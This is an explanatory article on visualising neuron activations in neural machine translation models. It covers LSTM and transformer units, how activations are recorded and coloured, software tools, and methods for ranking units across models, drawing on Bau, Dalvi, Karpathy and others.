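# Visualising neuron activations in neural machine translation

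## What a unit in a translation model is

Neural machine translation is the translation of text by a single neural network. Engineers train the network on source sentences paired with human translations, adjusting its weights until it gives high probability to those translations. Older statistical systems had separate parts for word choice, word order and fluency, so an engineer could inspect each part. A neural system has no such parts, and nobody gives it a grammar, but it still learns a good deal of grammar. In *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of translation models and found that the vectors carry information about parts of speech, word endings and syntactic relations.

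Those internal vectors are lists of numbers, one list for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Each position in the list is a unit, which many papers call a neuron. A unit's activation is its number at a given token. To visualise a unit, a researcher runs text through the model, records the unit's activation at every token and draws the result to see whether it matches a linguistic feature, such as verb tense or the stretch between two brackets. Units occur in several parts of the model, and the meaning of a high or low activation depends on the part.

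### One sentence through the model

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained models on United Nations documents to translate English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. The Spanish output for "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" was "El Comité apoyó los esfuerzos de las autoridades".

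The first step is to split the sentence into tokens, which here are eight words. Many systems also split rarer words into pieces based on how often letter sequences occur, and the splits need not follow grammatical boundaries. In an example from Belinkov and colleagues, "shooting" is split into "sho" and "oting", so a unit has two activations for one word. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by building a single vector for each word from its characters.

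Each token then gets an embedding, a vector of learned numbers. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) describes the usual arrangement as a large matrix with one column per vocabulary word. A word has the same column wherever it appears, so the two lower-case instances of "the" in the example have identical embeddings. A plot of an embedding unit could therefore only show differences between words.

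The encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence, adds context. In the models of Bau and colleagues, it is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that reads the tokens one by one and combines each with the state from the previous token. It has two layers of 500 units, and the second layer takes the output of the first as its input. The top layer therefore produces 8 × 500 = 4,000 numbers for the example sentence. Each unit in that layer produces eight of them, one per word, so a plot of unit 232, for example, shows its eight values. The two instances of "the" now have different values because different words came before them.

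When an encoder that runs only from left to right reaches the verb, it has processed only "The committee supported", so none of its units can reflect the later word "authorities" at that point. Many translation models add a second encoder that runs from right to left. A researcher plotting such a model's activations needs to know which encoder a unit belongs to before saying what it could be responding to.

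The decoder writes the translation one token at a time until it produces an end-of-sentence symbol. It has its own units, each with one activation per Spanish word, and these activations depend on the word just written and on a weighted average of the encoder's vectors. A mechanism called attention sets the weights by scoring how relevant each source word is to the next word of the translation. In Stahlberg's example, an English-German system translating "history is a great teacher" puts most of the weight on "is" when it writes "ist". Researchers also plot attention weights, and these plots are easy to confuse with activation plots. An attention plot has a number for every pair of source and target words, whereas an activation plot shows a single unit's activation on each token.

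### What a high, low or negative value can mean

An LSTM layer keeps two vectors at each token, a cell state *c* and a hidden state *h*. For a single unit, the equations that Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, set out come down to two lines:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

The subscript *t* is the token's position in the sequence. The letters *f*, *i* and *o* are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes at every token from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old cell value to keep. The input gate *i* sets how much of a new candidate value *g*, which is between −1 and 1, to add to the cell, and the output gate *o* sets how much of the cell value to pass to the hidden state.

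A hidden state is a number between 0 and 1 times a number between −1 and 1, so it always lies between −1 and 1. The cell state has no fixed limit, because each token can add or subtract almost 1, and these changes accumulate if the forget gate stays near 1.

Plotting the hidden state instead of the cell state can change what a unit appears to do. Suppose a unit adds 1 to its cell at every word of the example sentence. The cell state climbs 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8. With the output gate fully open, the hidden state goes 0.76, 0.96, 0.995, and is then too close to 1 for a colour scale to show the difference. A plot of the cell state therefore shows that the unit is a counter, while a plot of the hidden state makes it look like a switch that turns on near the start of the sentence and stays on.

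Real networks contain such units. Karpathy and colleagues found several cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, which makes them nearly perfect accumulators. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) plots the cell states of small LSTMs trained on artificial strings of brackets and finds that they keep counts, a behaviour it calls *dynamic counting*, though some units counted the length of the input instead. In their paper on *LSTMVis*, a tool for browsing activations, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) report that they found cell states easier to work with than hidden states.

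A hidden value near zero is ambiguous because the cell's own value may be near zero, or it may be large but blocked by a closed output gate. Negative values are informative. Bau and colleagues plotted one unit in an English-Spanish model that is positive inside parentheses and negative outside them, so its negative values carry as much information as its positive ones.

The sign of a unit's activation is arbitrary. Flipping the sign of the unit's candidate value and of every weight that multiplies the unit's output would leave the model's translations unchanged, so two models can represent the same property with opposite signs. Bau and colleagues found a unit in an English-Arabic model that tends to be positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, while the units that match it best in their English-French models show the reverse pattern. A unit's number is also arbitrary.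 The best parenthesis detectors in their three English-Spanish models were units 232, 208 and 47.

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017, and it soon replaced LSTMs in translation. A transformer has no cell state and does not process text token by token. Each token has a running vector that passes up through the layers. In every layer, attention first adds information from other tokens to this vector. Then a feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the running vector *x* by a matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get an update that it adds to *x*.

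$$u = \max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1), \qquad x \leftarrow x + W_2 u + b_2$$

This gives two kinds of unit. An element of the running vector *x* can be positive or negative and has no fixed bound. Normalisation steps keep rescaling it, so a value of 3 in one layer is not comparable to a value of 3 in another. An element of *u* is a feed-forward unit. In the original design its value is never negative, and at each token the unit adds its own fixed pattern to the running vector in proportion to that value, so a unit at zero adds nothing. Many later models replace the hard cut-off with smoother functions that allow some negative values. The original base model had 512 elements in the running vector and 2,048 feed-forward units in each of six encoder layers. If every word stays whole, the example sentence produces 6 × 2,048 × 8 = 98,304 feed-forward activations in the encoder alone.

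### One unit or many

These equations don't assign a particular role to any unit. Suppose the decoder uses two facts about a verb, its tense (+1 for present, −1 for past) and its number (+1 for singular, −1 for plural). The encoder could store each fact in its own unit. The information would then be localised, and a plot of the tense unit would show the verb's tense directly. The encoder could also distribute the information, with half the sum of the two values in unit A and half their difference in unit B. Later layers work with weighted sums of units, so they can recover tense as A + B and number as A − B and produce the same translations. A plot of unit A would show 1 on present singular verbs, −1 on past plural verbs and 0 on all other verbs, and a reader might mistake it for a singular-present unit or for noise. Training adjusts the weights only to make good translations more likely,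 and its objective has no term that favours either arrangement.

Researchers studied hidden units well before neural translation worked. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained small recurrent networks, with units between 0 and 1, to predict the next item in a sequence. One network had two hidden units and read a stream of bits in which every third bit showed whether the previous two differed. After training, one unit was highly active on runs of identical bits and the other on alternating bits, though nobody had assigned them those roles. Another network had 150 hidden units and learned from two- and three-word sentences. Elman averaged its whole hidden vector for each of 29 words, rather than looking at single units, and grouped the averages by similarity. The resulting tree separated verbs from nouns and animate nouns from inanimate ones. A footnote credits Tony Plate with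 the warning that averaging over contexts could produce such groups even in an untrained network, so the result needs checking on individual tokens.

A year later, Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, argued against networks built on the rule "one node/one concept". Such a network can't represent a sentence with more subjects than it has subject nodes, and the researcher has to decide in advance which concepts language needs. The nodes in Elman's networks had no such labels, and he analysed them using principal components, which are directions across many units. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, treat this work as the forerunner of later activation plots.

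Karpathy and colleagues brought attention back to single units in 2015. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, and coloured the text by the activation of one cell at a time. One cell started high on each new line and decayed until the line ended. Others were on inside quotation marks, or inside the brackets after an "if". One quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. The pictures are striking, but they are chosen examples, and Strobelt and colleagues noted that people who inspected hidden states this way also found a lot of noise. In 2016, Shi, Knight and Yuret found units that track length in translation models. Two years later, Bau and colleagues wrote that there was still little work on single units in translation.

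There is some reason to expect single units to hold specific information in parts of a translation model. In an LSTM, each cell has its own forget gate. To carry a fact from an opening bracket to the closing one, the network must keep the right gates open throughout, which is probably easier with one cell than with fifty. Bau and colleagues found that position in the sentence tended to sit in a few units, while the identity of the current word was often spread over many. They suggest this is because position is simple, whereas a word carries several kinds of information. The case is weakest for the transformer's running vector, because nearly every operation on it, apart from normalisation, mixes its elements together, so there is little to align a property with a single element. Feed-forward units are different because the cut-off at zero applies to each of them separately.

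### Measures used for units and translations

Five measures recur in this literature, and the two-unit example shows how three of them work. Assume that tense and number are independent and each evenly split.

Correlation (Pearson's ρ) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Unit A has a correlation of 0.71 with tense. The English-Arabic tense unit described above has a correlation of −0.69 with its best match among the English-French models, and the minus sign reflects the harmless flip.

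R² is the share of a quantity's variance that a fitted model predicts. For a straight-line fit with one predictor, it equals the squared correlation, so unit A predicts tense with an R² of 0.5. With many units as predictors, it measures how well they predict the quantity together.

Explained variance compares how much a unit *x* varies overall with how much it still varies once some property *c* is known:

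$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid c)]}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

Unit A has a variance of 1/2 over all verbs and 1/4 among verbs of the same tense, so tense explains 50% of its variance. R² is also 50% here, but unlike R², explained variance does not assume a linear relationship. A unit whose activation is high at both ends of a sentence and low in the middle can have an R² near zero against position and an explained variance near 100%. Bau and colleagues report a unit in one English-Spanish model for which position explains 92% of the variance.

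F1 measures how well a unit detects a property. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that have the property, recall is the share of tokens with the property that the unit flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). If a unit flags ten tokens as bracketed, eight of them correctly, in a text with sixteen bracketed tokens, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. Bau and colleagues scored every unit this way for text inside parentheses, quotes or brackets. In two of their three English-French models, the best unit scored much higher than the second best (0.60 against 0.27, and 0.61 against 0.35). In the third, the top two units scored 0.37 and 0.35. The three models had the same design but were trained on different parts of the corpus. The third model may have spread the information over more units, or it may have tracked brackets less well; the F1 scores fit either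 explanation.

BLEU scores translations from 0 to 100. It takes the share of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the output that also occur in a human reference, combines the four shares by a geometric mean, and penalises output that is too short. Suppose the Spanish sentence above is the reference and a model writes "apoya" (supports) instead of "apoyó" (supported). The shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, and the score falls from 100 to 59. Because one wrong word can lower a short sentence's score this much, researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set. Any other wrong word in the same place would also give 59, so we can't tell from a drop in BLEU alone whether the model changed the tense or mistranslated the verb.

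## Recording activations and drawing them

To plot a unit, a researcher chooses a trained model, a layer and a component of that layer, such as an LSTM's hidden state or a transformer's feed-forward units. The researcher then runs text through the model without changing its weights and copies the component's values into a table with one row per token and one column per unit. A second list records each token with its sentence number and position, so the researcher can trace any value back to a word.

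### Building the table

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) built such tables from the encoders of models that translated English to French, French to English and German to English. Each encoder had two bidirectional LSTM layers with 500-dimensional states. In the paper, 50 units are 2.5% of the total, so a table has 2,000 columns, which matches two layers times two directions times 500 units. Unit 1902 is one of these columns, but identifying its layer and direction requires knowing the order in which the researchers joined the four blocks.

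These tables get large. Dalvi and colleagues used 20,000 sentences to train their classifiers. At 25 tokens per sentence, that is 500,000 rows and a billion numbers, or 4 GB at the usual 32 bits each. Recording the 12,288 feed-forward units in a base transformer's encoder for the same sentences would take about 25 GB. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) describes a toolkit that can store each number in 16 bits, which halves the space. Sixteen bits keep about three significant digits, and no reader can see finer differences in a colour. *diagNNose* (2020), a library for language models, writes activations to disk as it extracts them, so a researcher can revise the analysis without extracting them again.

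Programmers usually copy the values with a hook, a small function that runs whenever the component it is attached to produces output. However, the standard LSTM in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, returns the top layer's hidden state at every token but the cell state only after the last token. A researcher who wants to plot the cell state at each token, where a counting unit is easiest to see, has to run the network one token at a time or rewrite the layer.

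### Joining word pieces

If the model splits words into pieces, the table has a row for each piece, but linguistic labels such as "plural noun" apply to whole words, so the researcher has to reduce several activations to one for each word. NeuroX offers the activation of the first piece or the last piece, or the average, and some researchers might prefer the maximum.

The choice can decide whether a pattern appears. The language model BERT splits "Mauritians" into "ma", "uri", "tian" and "s". If a unit responds to the plural ending, it might take the values 0.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 on these pieces. The first piece gives 0.0, the average gives 0.25, and both the last piece and the maximum give 0.8. If the unit's sign is flipped, which makes no difference to the model, the last piece gives −0.8 but the maximum gives 0.0, so the response to the plural no longer shows. Taking the value furthest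 from zero and keeping its sign avoids this.

Averaging also lowers the value for words split into more pieces. If the same unit takes the values 0.0 and 0.8 on a plural with only two pieces, the average is 0.4 rather than 0.25. Rare words tend to have more pieces, so the unit would appear to respond more weakly to rare plurals. Taking the maximum has the opposite bias, because a word with more pieces is more likely to have a high value by chance.

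For an encoder that reads from left to right, the last piece of a word is a sensible default, because the network hasn't read the whole word until it reaches that piece. For one that reads from right to left, the first piece is a sensible default for the same reason. In a transformer encoder, attention gives every piece access to information from all the others, so neither the first nor the last piece has this advantage.

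The researcher must also match pieces to words within the full sentence. In an example from the NeuroX paper, a French tokenizer keeps "qu'" whole in one context and splits it in two in another, so splitting each word separately would misalign the rows. Some rows, such as the one for the end-of-sentence marker, belong to no word but are still worth keeping. In *NeuroX*, which describes the first version of the toolkit, Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues (2019) show a unit that responds to this marker, and the unit would be hard to recognise without the marker's row.

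### Recording the decoder

An encoder reads a given source sentence, but a decoder reads a translation, and the researcher has to decide whose translation it will be.

In normal use, each word the model outputs becomes the decoder's next input. Recording during normal use captures the activations that accompanied the translation, which a researcher needs to investigate a particular mistake. But two models will output different sentences, so their tables don't line up, and automatic taggers may mislabel garbled output. A researcher can instead feed the decoder the human reference word by word, regardless of what the model would have output. Every model then receives the same words, and the researcher can label them once. However, the reference can push the decoder into states it would not have reached by itself. If the model would have output "apoya" (supports) and the researcher feeds it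 "apoyó" (supported), a tense unit's later values may reflect the reference's tense instead of the model's.

Many systems use beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and discards the less likely ones. A hook that copies everything would mix activations from discarded translations with those from the final one. A simple fix is to wait until the search ends, then record activations while feeding the final translation back through the decoder as if it were a reference.

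The word the decoder reads and the word the model predicts are one step apart. When the decoder reads "Comité" in "El Comité apoyó", it computes the state from which the model predicts "apoyó". A unit that helps to produce past-tense verbs may therefore have a high activation at this step. The unit looks like a noun detector if the plot labels each row with the word just read, but like a verb detector if it uses the word predicted next. Printing both words under each value removes the ambiguity.

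In *Seq2Seq-Vis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018) show this offset in a German-English model. The model translated "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird" as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", leaving out "dunkel" (dark). Their tool finds the training examples whose decoder states are closest to a chosen one. For the states at "gets" and "streets", the neighbouring examples had "dark", "darker" or "darkness" one word to the right of the highlighted word. The decoder's state was suitable for the missing word, but an analyst who read only the highlighted words could have missed this.

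### Scaling and colour

To colour a word, the researcher converts its activation *a* to a number between −1 and 1:

$$s = \max\!\left(-1,\; \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{a}{m}\right)\right)$$

Here *m* is the size of activation that gets full colour. A value of *s* near zero appears white. The choice of *m* matters a great deal. Suppose a unit takes the values below on an eight-token sentence, while its activations range from −0.5 to 0.5 over the whole corpus. Scaling within the sentence sets *m* to 0.02, the largest value in the sentence, while scaling over the corpus sets it to 0.5.

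| Word | Activation | Scaled within the sentence | Scaled over the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| committee | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| supported | −0.01 | −0.50 | −0.02 |
| the | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| efforts | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| of | −0.02 | −1.00 | −0.04 |
| the | −0.01 | −0.50 | −0.02 |
| authorities | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

When red marks positive values and the colours are scaled over the corpus, the sentence is almost uniformly white. This is the better description because the unit's values here cover only 4% of its usual range, so the sentence probably contains little of what the unit responds to. Scaling within the sentence makes the unit look like a noun detector, because it colours "committee" and "efforts" full red, "authorities" half red and no other word red.

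Corpus scaling can also make ordinary variation hard to see if a unit has an extreme activation. Suppose nearly all of a unit's activations lie between −3 and 3, but it reaches 60 on one token. If *m* is set to 60, an activation of 3 gets only 5% of full colour. A common remedy is to set *m* to a high percentile of the absolute values, such as the 99th, and give everything beyond it full colour.

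The researcher also has to decide which value to show as white. If a unit's activation always lies between 0.5 and 0.7, a scale centred on zero colours every word red. Subtracting the unit's average over the corpus makes the variation visible, but blue then means "below average" instead of "negative", and the caption should say so. For a feed-forward unit whose activation is never negative, a single colour that darkens as the activation increases is enough.

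Colour conventions differ even between papers that share authors. Red is positive and blue is negative in the plots by Bau and colleagues and in Belinkov and Glass's plot of a position unit. In the position plot by Dalvi and colleagues, the colours are reversed. A reader comparing position units across these papers could easily conclude that two units have opposite signs when they have the same sign.

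### What each display shows and hides

The most common display is running text with each word's background coloured by one unit's activation. Dalvi and colleagues use it for unit 1902, on a sentence that begins "Supports the efforts of the Libyan authorities to recover funds misappropriated". The unit has a large positive value on "Supports" and a large negative one on "misappropriated", and they describe the unit as responding to third-person present verbs and past-tense verbs. The display keeps every word in context, so a reader can check this description against the sentence. Here "misappropriated" is a participle describing the funds, so the plot doesn't show whether the unit responds to past tense, participles or the ending "-ed".

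Their plot of unit 590, a German article unit, has a similar gap. The sentence contains "ein" and "eine" but no definite article ("der", "die" or "das"), so the plot doesn't show whether the unit responds to articles in general or only to indefinite ones. Coloured text has room for only a few sentences. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, warns that an interpretation based on a particular example may not reflect a unit's role over a large corpus.

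A grid shows many units at once, with a row for each unit, a column for each token and each cell coloured by activation. It is useful for spotting a layer whose units are mostly inactive. Strobelt and colleagues tried grids in an early version of LSTMVis but abandoned them because grids become unreadable as the number of units grows, people judge values poorly from colour, and readers see patterns among neighbouring rows. Unit numbers are arbitrary, so three adjacent red rows are no more significant than three far apart.

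LSTMVis instead draws each unit as a line, with words on the horizontal axis and activation on the vertical. Height is easier to compare than colour, so gradual changes stand out. A line would suit unit 1903 in the work of Dalvi and colleagues, which is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. In coloured text, a reader can see that order but not whether the value rises steadily or in steps. Lines also make it easy to overlay sentences of different lengths. If the lines coincide when plotted against word number, the unit probably counts words. If they coincide only when plotted against the fraction of the sentence completed, it follows relative position. However, Strobelt and colleagues found that more than 500 lines at once were hard to analyse. They came to prefer lines by building prototypes and listening to users. Belinkov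 and Glass point out that only a few studies have tested with people how well visualisations work.

A list of the words with the highest activations covers the whole corpus in one row. Dalvi and colleagues give the top ten for three units in an English-French model. The table puts the months in calendar order, the negation words in alphabetical order and the numbers in order of size, rather than ranking them by activation:

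| Unit | Label | Top ten words |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | Month | January, February, April, May, July, August, September, October, December, presidential |
| 1960 | Negation | appeal, neither, no, No, none, nor, not, nothing, or, whether |
| 1590 | Number | 10, 33, 37, 43, 47, 48, 49, 50, 51, 61 |

The labels are reasonable, but none of the lists shows for certain what its unit does. The list for unit 1925 includes nine months and "presidential", but not March, June or November. The list for unit 1960 has seven negative words, but also "or", "whether" and "appeal". Every entry for unit 1590 is a two-digit number, so the list doesn't show whether the unit responds to numbers of any size or only to two-digit ones. Lists can also suggest a different label from the one the researchers chose. In the 2023 NeuroX paper, Dalvi and colleagues list "achieves", "drops", "installments", "steps", "lapses"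 and "refunds" for a unit in the language model XLNet that they label as third-person singular verbs. "Installments" can only be a noun, so the final "-s" may matter more than the part of speech.

The ranking method also affects these lists. Ranking each word by its single highest activation favours common words, which have more chances to score high. Ranking by average activation favours rare words, because one unusual occurrence can decide the average. Requiring a minimum number of occurrences helps reduce this bias towards rare words. A list of the highest values also leaves out negative activations. For unit 1902, it would probably show present-tense verbs and omit past-tense ones, so a unit with signed values needs a list of the lowest values too. Looking only at top examples also makes most units seem more selective than they are.

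Word lists also discard context. Bau and colleagues found a unit that is strongly negative on numbers that open a sentence, such as the "31" at the start of a numbered paragraph, but not on numbers elsewhere. They suggest that it detects the start of list items. A list of the unit's most negative words would contain numbers, so a reader could conclude that it detects numbers in general. A plot of its activation at each position, averaged over sentences, would dip at the first word, so a reader could conclude that it tracks position. Coloured text shows that the unit is strongly negative only when a word is both a number and the first in its sentence.

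A histogram counts how many tokens fall in each range of activation. It discards the words and their order, but unlike a word list it includes every token. For a unit like 1925, it would show whether the top words form a separate group, say around 0.9 with almost nothing between 0.4 and 0.8, or are the end of a smooth slope. A separate group would make the unit look like a switch, while a smooth slope would mean that many other words score nearly as high as the months. If only 3% of tokens are inside brackets, the bracket unit's second hump is easy to miss on an ordinary count axis but visible on a logarithmic one. The researcher can also use the histogram to find the percentile needed to set *m* for coloured text.

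### Software

The first version of NeuroX was a graphical program for looking at single units. It showed the source sentence and its translation beside a ranked list of units. Selecting a unit coloured the text and brought up the unit's statistics and top words. The user could also switch units off or change their values and see the effect on the translation. Dalvi and colleagues described this version as usable with any neural model, but the 2023 paper says it supported only one translation library. The 2023 version is a Python library that works with models from Hugging Face, a large public collection. It can also list the components of other PyTorch models so that the user can choose which to record. For text without linguistic labels, the user can write a simple rule, such as "ends in -ing", and the library labels the words that match.

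In LSTMVis, the user starts by marking a phrase, such as "a little prince", instead of choosing a unit, and sets a threshold. The tool selects the units that stay at or above the threshold throughout the phrase, and the user can also require them to be below it just before or after. It then searches the corpus for other stretches of text where many of the same units are on, and displays the 50 best matches. In a language model of newspaper text, selecting a noun phrase returned almost all noun phrases. Strobelt and colleagues rarely found single units in text that they could interpret, apart from those for features such as quotes, brackets and commas, which is a reason to search by groups of units. With a positive threshold, however, strongly negative units count as off, so a unit that is negative on past-tense verbs would never be selected for one.

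Seq2Seq-Vis works with whole vectors and is designed to trace translation errors. It shows the encoder, the decoder, the attention weights, the most likely next words and the beam search, and lets the user force a different word at any point. In the "dunkel" example, the model gave "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark", and the search never followed "dark". When the user forced "dark", the model completed the sentence correctly. Strobelt and colleagues concluded that the beam was probably too narrow, which plots of encoder or decoder units would not have revealed.

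TransformerLens, a Python library, is a good starting point for recording activations from current translation models. It can store any internal activation of a supported model and change activations while the model runs. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a major new version in April. Earlier versions reimplemented every model inside the library, which was slow and sometimes introduced errors. The new version attaches hooks to the original Hugging Face models instead. It launched with support for 48 model designs, and the TransformerLens documentation now lists more than 50. A copy of the code on GitCode includes additions for encoder-decoder translators, covering 154 Marian models (the "opus-mt" series, each usually for one language pair) and the multilingual M2M100, NLLB-200 and mBART.

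The library's change notes describe several details that affect plots of these models. M2M100 needs a token naming the target language. If it is omitted, the activations are recorded with no target language specified. In these models, the encoder multiplies each embedding by the square root of its number of elements (32 for 1,024 elements). The hook records M2M100's embeddings after this multiplication and Marian's before it, so their values are on different scales. Older versions of TransformerLens also adjusted a model's weights on loading by default, while the new version leaves them as published. The adjustment keeps the model's predictions the same but can shift the values in the running vector, so two plots of the same unit may differ only because of the software version.

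*Comgra* (Dietz, Fellenz and colleagues, 2024) presents a browser-based tool that shows summary statistics and raw activations side by side. The paper also lists pyvene and nnsight as libraries for inspecting and altering models. For an LSTM translator, which TransformerLens does not cover, a researcher can use NeuroX's general PyTorch extractor or write the hooks by hand.

Recording the same sentence twice and comparing the activations is a useful check with any tool. Many networks use dropout during training, which sets some values to zero at random, and it should be off during recording. The change notes for TransformerLens describe a bug that left dropout on for some models, so repeated runs gave different activations. A reader could easily mistake this randomness in a heat map for a weak response to the text.

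## Choosing which units to look at

At five minutes per plot, a researcher would need about 42 hours to look at the 500 units in the top encoder layer of one of Bau and colleagues' models, and 1,024 hours for the 12,288 feed-forward units in a base transformer's encoder. In practice people look at a few dozen, so how they pick those units largely determines what they find.

### Ranking units by agreement between models

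Bau and colleagues rank units without linguistic labels. They assume that separately trained translation models learn much of the same information, so a unit with a close counterpart in another model is probably useful.

To test this, they trained 18 of the two-layer, 500-unit LSTM models described earlier: three for each of the five target languages, and three auto-encoders, which learn to reproduce the English sentence. They trained each model on 500,000 sentences of United Nations text, using a different part of the corpus for each model in a group of three. Every encoder takes English input, so all 18 can process the same test sentences, and row 1,000 of every activation table corresponds to the same word. A unit's column in one table can therefore be correlated with any column in another.

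The simplest ranking is MaxCorr. For unit *i* of model *m*, it takes the strongest correlation with any unit *j* in any other model *m′*:

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\;m' \neq m} |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|$$

The bars mean that the sign is ignored, which makes sense for LSTM units because their signs are arbitrary. Dalvi and colleagues use a very similar score, but their printed formula has no bars, so it would give a low score to a unit whose only close counterparts have the opposite sign.

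MinCorr finds the best match in each of the other models separately, then keeps the weakest of these matches:

$$\text{MinCorr}(x_i^m) = \min_{m' \neq m}\; \max_j |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|$$

A unit needs a good counterpart in every model to score well.

The regression ranking, LinReg, predicts the unit from all 500 units of another model at once and ranks it by the mean squared error that remains:

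$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[(x_i^m - w \cdot x^{m'} - b)^2\right]$$

A small error means that the other model has the same information, even if none of its units holds it alone. A unit that barely varies also gets a small raw error, so it is safer to divide the error by the unit's variance.

An invented example shows how these scores differ. Model 1 has a position unit, a bracket unit and a tense unit. Models 2 and 3 spread tense over two mixed units, like units A and B in the earlier example. Each mixed unit correlates with tense at only 0.71, but their sum recovers it exactly. The last column gives the regression error as a share of the unit's variance, averaged over models 2 and 3.

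| Unit in model 1 | Best match in model 2 | Best match in model 3 | MaxCorr | MinCorr | Regression error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Brackets | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Tense | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

MaxCorr ranks the bracket unit first, MinCorr the position unit, and regression the tense unit. A researcher who plotted only the top-ranked unit would get a different impression of the model from each method.

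The fourth method, SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), ranks directions, which are weighted sums of units. It first reduces each model's activations to the directions that account for most of their variance (99% in the work of Bau and colleagues). It then finds the pair of directions, one from each model, whose values correlate most strongly, then the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Between models 1 and 2 above, it would pair the tense unit with the sum of the two mixed units, with a correlation of 1.

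A researcher can colour text by the value of a direction as well as by the value of a single unit, but a direction's value may combine all 500 units. *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (2019) uses SVCCA to compare whole layers of translation models, averaging the correlations into one similarity score. It uses SVCCA partly because the score doesn't depend on how a layer's units are scaled or linearly mixed. This also means that SVCCA can't show whether a property sits in one unit or is spread over hundreds.

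### What each ranking brings up

Bau and colleagues list the top 20 units or directions from each ranking for one English-Spanish model, with the share of variance that position and word identity each explain. Counting the entries where one of these explains at least half gives the following:

| Ranking | Mostly position | Mostly word identity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | 4 | 9 | 7 |
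| MinCorr | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Regression | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 18 | 1 |

MinCorr mostly selects units that track position. MaxCorr does so less often, though its top two units both track position. Regression and SVCCA tend to select units that track word identity, including units for conjunctions, punctuation and determiners such as "the" and "this".

The seven MaxCorr units in the last column will probably interest a linguist most. Bau and colleagues link three of them to noun-phrase boundaries, and one each to brackets, dates, the words after "and" or "or", and verbs with their auxiliaries. These properties depend on context, so a word list would show them poorly.

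The bracket units show how much the choice of ranking matters. In 10 of the 15 translation models, the unit that best detects brackets is in the top 20 by MaxCorr. It is in the top 20 by regression in one model and by MinCorr in none. Its median rank is 12 by MaxCorr, 45 by regression and 60 by MinCorr. But in one English-French model, it ranks 228th out of 500 by MaxCorr.

MinCorr misses properties that are of little use in even one of the models. For the English-Arabic tense unit, the best match drops from 0.69 in one of the French models to 0.18 in one of the Chinese models and 0.03 in one of the auto-encoders. The unit's MinCorr score is therefore 0.03, or 0.18 without the auto-encoders. Bau and colleagues suggest that tense matters less in Chinese models because Chinese lacks explicit tense marking, and an auto-encoder can copy a verb without identifying its tense. Position in the sentence,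 however, is of some use in every model.

MaxCorr and MinCorr are nearly equal when the models are more alike. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared feed-forward units in five GPT-2 language models that differed only in their random starting weights. For the average unit in the medium-sized model, the correlation with its best match was only 0.049 higher in the other model that matched it most closely than in the one that matched it least closely. The two rankings therefore probably differ in translation because the models have different target languages and training data.

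Gurnee and colleagues also added a baseline that the translation work lacked. When a unit is compared with thousands of others, its highest correlation will be fairly high even if the unit is unremarkable. They therefore randomly mixed the units within each layer of the other model, found the best match among the mixtures, and subtracted its correlation from that of the best match among the real units. In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 units (1.3%) had a difference above 0.5, compared with 4.16% in the small model. Without such a baseline, a MaxCorr score of 0.69 is hard to judge, although the ranking may still be useful.

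These methods need several models, and training them takes a lot of computation, but copies saved during a single training run may be enough. When Bau and colleagues ranked the units of the final English-Spanish model by comparing it with its earlier checkpoints, 34 of the top 50 matched those from the ranking against other models. For an English-Arabic model, 33 did. A unit tends to resemble its earlier versions whether or not it is useful, so some agreement between checkpoints is guaranteed. The other models don't share this history, which makes the overlap between the two rankings reassuring.

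### Erasing the top and bottom of the list

A high rank shows that a unit has a counterpart elsewhere. To find out whether the model depends on it, Bau and colleagues ran the encoder as usual, set chosen units to zero at every source word, and then ran the decoder. They zeroed more and more units, starting from either the top or the bottom of the ranking, and measured BLEU each time.

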